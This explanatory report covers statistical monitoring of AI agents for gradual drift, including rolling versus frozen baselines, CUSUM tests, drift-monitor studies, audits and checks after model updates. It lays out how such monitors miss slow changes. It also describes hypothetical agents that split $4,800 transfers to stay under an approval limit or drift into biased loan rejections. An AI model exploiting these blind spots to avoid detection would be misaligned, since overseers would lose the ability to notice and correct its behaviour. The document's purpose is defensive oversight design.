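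Requiring review can lead to approval fatigue. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) warn in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a fleet of agents generates more approval requests than people can meaningfully review. The 2009 security framework tried to reduce the reviewing by training a classifier on analysts' past decisions. The classifier sorted unusual events into normal evolution, suspicious events and attacks, and only normal evolution updated the baseline. But each attack that the classifier mistakes for normal evolution makes similar attacks look more familiar.

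Whether an expiring approval is ever reviewed depends on what renews it. Elastic's rule, which looks back over 30 days of logs, in effect renews an item every time it appears, so a domain that the agent contacts weekly never becomes new again. An approval that expires a year after a person granted it comes up for review however often the agent uses it. If each of the 500 agents has its own list of 300 destinations, annual expiry would create 411 reviews a day, about as many as there are first-time events. A shared list of approved suppliers would reduce this considerably, and the company could reserve short expiry periods for destinations that receive files or bank details.

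### Speed and distance

Baselines that consist of numbers have the same problem, and here it is possible to calculate exactly what a rolling baseline misses. Suppose the company tracks how many supplier records the invoice agent reads each day. If b is the baseline and x is today's number, a common way to update b is

b ← b + a(x − b),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new value.

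Suppose x rises by r each day, and let e be the gap between x and b just before an update. The update closes the gap by ae and the next day's rise widens it by r, so the next gap is (1 − a)e + r. The gap stops changing when e = r/a. If the agent starts at 200 records a day and reads one more each day than the day before, a rolling baseline with a = 0.1 ends up trailing by 1/0.1 = 10 records.

| Day | Records read | Gap from the rolling baseline | Gap from a baseline frozen at 200 |
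|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 30 | 230 | 9.6 | 30 |
| 100 | 300 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 200 | 400 | 10.0 | 200 |

An alarm set to go off when the gap exceeds 30 would do so on day 31 with the frozen baseline, which measures the total change. It would never go off with the rolling baseline, which measures the speed of the change, even though the agent's reading has doubled.

Distance can also be measured for lists of destinations. An agent that starts using one new destination a week raises one alert a week under the one-use rule, so the alert rate is the same in December as in January. If the company also keeps last January's reviewed list, it can calculate the share of the agent's uploads that now go to destinations not on that list. A share of 30% would deserve a look even if each addition seemed harmless at the time.

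### Adding up small departures

Daily numbers vary by chance, so a small but lasting change may stay hidden for a long time if the overseer judges each day separately. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the small departures together. Its rule is

S ← max(0, S + x − m − k),

with an alarm when S exceeds h. Here m is the normal average, k is an allowance for harmless variation and h is the alarm threshold. A day above m + k raises the sum and a day below lowers it. The sum can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't offset a later rise.

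*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides by Bourazas (2026), recommends setting k to half the size of the shift the overseer wants to catch, because this detects that shift fastest for a given rate of false alarms. The value of h then sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay.

Suppose the invoice agent normally looks up suppliers' bank details 20 times a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and the company wants to catch a rise of 4 lookups a day. The company sets k to 2 and h to 20. From day 5, the agent makes more lookups.

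| Day | Lookups (x) | x − m − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 23 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 26 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 27 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 15 |
| 11 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| 12 | 26 | 4 | 22 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the eighth day of the higher level. A rule that flags only days more than three standard deviations above normal would not have flagged any of these days, because the highest count was 27 and the threshold would have been at least 33.

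*Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, an article from the statistics software company JMP, gives the average waiting times for these settings. The figures are for the usual version of the test, which also runs a second sum to detect decreases. The last column is calculated for a rule that flags any day more than three standard deviations from normal.

| Change in the daily average | Average wait with CUSUM | Average wait with the single-day rule |
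|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 465 days | 370 days |
| 2 lookups | 38 days | 155 days |
| 4 lookups | 10.4 days | 44 days |

At a rate of one false alarm every 465 days per test, 500 agents with one test each would produce about one false alarm a day. If the company tracked ten measures per agent, it would get about 11 a day. A ten-day delay in detection may be acceptable for a slowly developing habit, but not for a single harmful upload.

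The test measures accumulated change only if m stays fixed. Suppose lookups rise by one every ten days, with no random variation. With m fixed at 20, the sum passes 20 on day 40. If m is instead a rolling average with a = 0.1, the gap between x and m settles at 0.1/0.1 = 1. This is less than the allowance of 2, so the sum stays at zero.

These waiting times are also based on the assumptions that the daily counts are independent, follow a bell curve and have a known average and spread. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that such assumptions are impractical for the text that goes into and out of generative AI systems. Counts of tool calls are simpler than text, but the invoice agent will still be busier at the end of each month. The company could avoid some false alarms by tracking lookups per invoice instead of lookups per day.

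Early tests with language models have been discouraging. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to long dialogues with two other models. Each model had 18 dialogues with a change and 12 without. A cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of the 18 changes with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold on another measure caught 11 changes with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also flagged 6 of the 12 unchanged dialogues with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma. The samples are small and the rules measured features of the dialogues rather than tool calls, but the results suggest that an overseer should retune the test for each model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies cumulative sums to running agents, but it covers only four kinds of failure, which the researchers introduced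 on purpose.

### A slow baseline and a fast one

A frozen baseline becomes less useful once the agent's legitimate work has changed. If the invoice agent now has good reasons to read 400 records a day, an alarm based on the old figure of 200 sounds every day. When the agent reads 500 records one day, the alarm sounds just as it would on any other day. A rolling baseline of about 390 would show the jump as a gap of 110. Keeping both baselines covers more cases than either alone.

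| Event | Fast rolling baseline | Frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A burst on one day | Alarm | Alarm, unless earlier growth has already set it off |
| A slow rise over a year | No alarm | Alarm |
| A sudden but honest increase that lasts | Alarm for the first few weeks | Alarm until someone reviews the change and resets the baseline |

For the rolling baseline, AWS suggests a window of a week for agents that developers are still changing, and a month or longer for stable ones. The frozen baseline should change only after someone has reviewed the difference, but frequent resets turn it into another rolling baseline. If a reviewer accepts a 10% increase every quarter, the agent's activity will more than double in two years, even though each review covers only a small change. The company should also keep the first reviewed baseline and show reviewers the total change since then.

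### Drift monitors for agents

Researchers have proposed several monitors that look for gradual change in agents, but the evidence for them comes mostly from simulations. Rath simulated 847 multi-agent workflows and used the first 20 interactions of each as its baseline. An index of 12 measures compared later behaviour with the baseline over rolling windows of 50 interactions, including which tools the agents used, in what order, and how often a person had to step in. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. The success rate was 51% in workflows that drifted badly, compared with 87% in stable ones.

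These numbers depend on how Rath modelled the agents, so real agents may drift much faster or more slowly. The estimated effects of the remedies have the same limitation. Adding examples from the baseline period to an agent's instructions reduced drift by 70% in the simulation, so it is reasonable to try, but there is little reason to expect the same reduction in practice.

An index that averages many measures can also hide a large change in one of them. Each of Rath's three measures of tool use makes up a twelfth of the index, so if one dropped from perfect stability to zero, the index would fall by only 0.083. If the index began at 0.94, the typical value at the start of Rath's tests, it would still be above 0.85, the level at which he counts drift as detectable. An overseer should therefore set a separate alarm for each important measure.

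*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes *RiskGate*, a monitor that compares recent transactions and tool calls with a reference mix, using windows of 300 and 200 events. The paper works through two invented cases by hand and reports no measured detection rates. In one case, an agent tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 limit for a second approval. After four transfers the drift score is about 0.002, far below its threshold of 0.085, because the agent often makes transfers anyway. A separate rule adds up the transfers and blocks the fifth, which would bring the total to $24,000. As written, the rule would apply from the third transfer, since it needs only three small transfers that together exceed the limit.

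In the other case, which again shows the trouble with averages, an agent that handles loan applications gradually starts rejecting more people from a minority group. An index that combines three measures would take about 1,200 more decisions to reach zero, while the fairness measure alone would reach its warning level in 157. Marín and Chaudhary also support their claim that agents can become unsafe within hundreds of operations by citing Rath's median of 73 interactions as observed data. That median comes from a simulation, so it is weak support.

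*Recursive Governance* comes closest to combining frozen and rolling baselines. It converts an agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. For the riskiest agents, it averages at least 500 of these lists into a frozen reference, and people must check at least 10% of the examples behind it. The monitor then measures the angle between this reference and the average of the latest 100 runs. A moderate departure goes to a person, and a departure more than 1.5 times the threshold leads to quarantine.

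In a simulation with 17 agents, the monitor flagged all seven whose behaviour Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj had altered and none of the other ten. They used artificial numbers in place of real reasoning and made the alterations large, with scores 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the simulation did not test slow change. It did show that an overseer could easily set the threshold too low. When they set it by comparing two halves of the reference data, about 90% of the unaltered high-risk agents exceeded it, because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250. The overseer should calculate the threshold using the same sample sizes as the live comparison.

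*Nautilus Compass* (2026), another drift detector, has an AUROC of 0.92 on an artificial test set, but its developers say they have not yet followed real users over time. None of these studies shows how quickly working agents drift or how many false alarms a drift monitor raises over a year. *Recursive Governance* and the *RiskGate* paper acknowledge that an adversary who knows the baseline may be able to stay within it.

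### Limits, audits and fresh reviews

A limit on total change works without identifying which action goes too far. The company could let new payees into its rolling baseline until 5% of a month's payments go to unreviewed accounts, then add no more until someone reviews the backlog. Fixed limits on totals, such as the amount an agent may pay one supplier in a month without a second approval, work the same way.

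The company can also restrict who may relax a limit. In *RiskGate*, software can tighten alarm thresholds, but only a person can loosen them. This stops an attacker from manipulating the automatic adjustments to make the monitor more tolerant. However, a monitor that has become too strict will keep blocking legitimate work until a person loosens the thresholds.

Random audits cover familiar actions, which a novelty trigger ignores. If 1% of an agent's calls are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and reading the sample at one minute per call takes five hours. If one call in 10,000 is bad, the chance falls to 3%. Audits of this size therefore find habits reliably but usually miss isolated incidents. Auditing all 500 invoice agents separately would take 2,500 hours, but if the habit comes from the model they share, 300 calls drawn from the whole group are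 enough.

After a model update, the company can compare the two versions directly. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and measuring

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

the share of requests x for which the two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If the new version treats 6 of 200 stored invoices differently, D is 3%, and someone can read those six. A difference isn't necessarily a fault.

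This measure misses changes within an outcome. Both versions might pay an invoice but send the money to different accounts, so the company should compare the account numbers too. It should also run the old version several times to see how many of the differences would have appeared without an update. The company could repeat the test every night to catch updates that the provider doesn't announce.

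*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes gates that block any update failing such tests until someone has reviewed it. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj would go further and suspend the agent after any model change, discard its reference and build a new one. For the invoice agent, some of the old baseline would still be valid. The list of approved suppliers records the company's decisions, which don't depend on the model, but statistics on the order and number of calls describe how the previous model behaved and need replacing.
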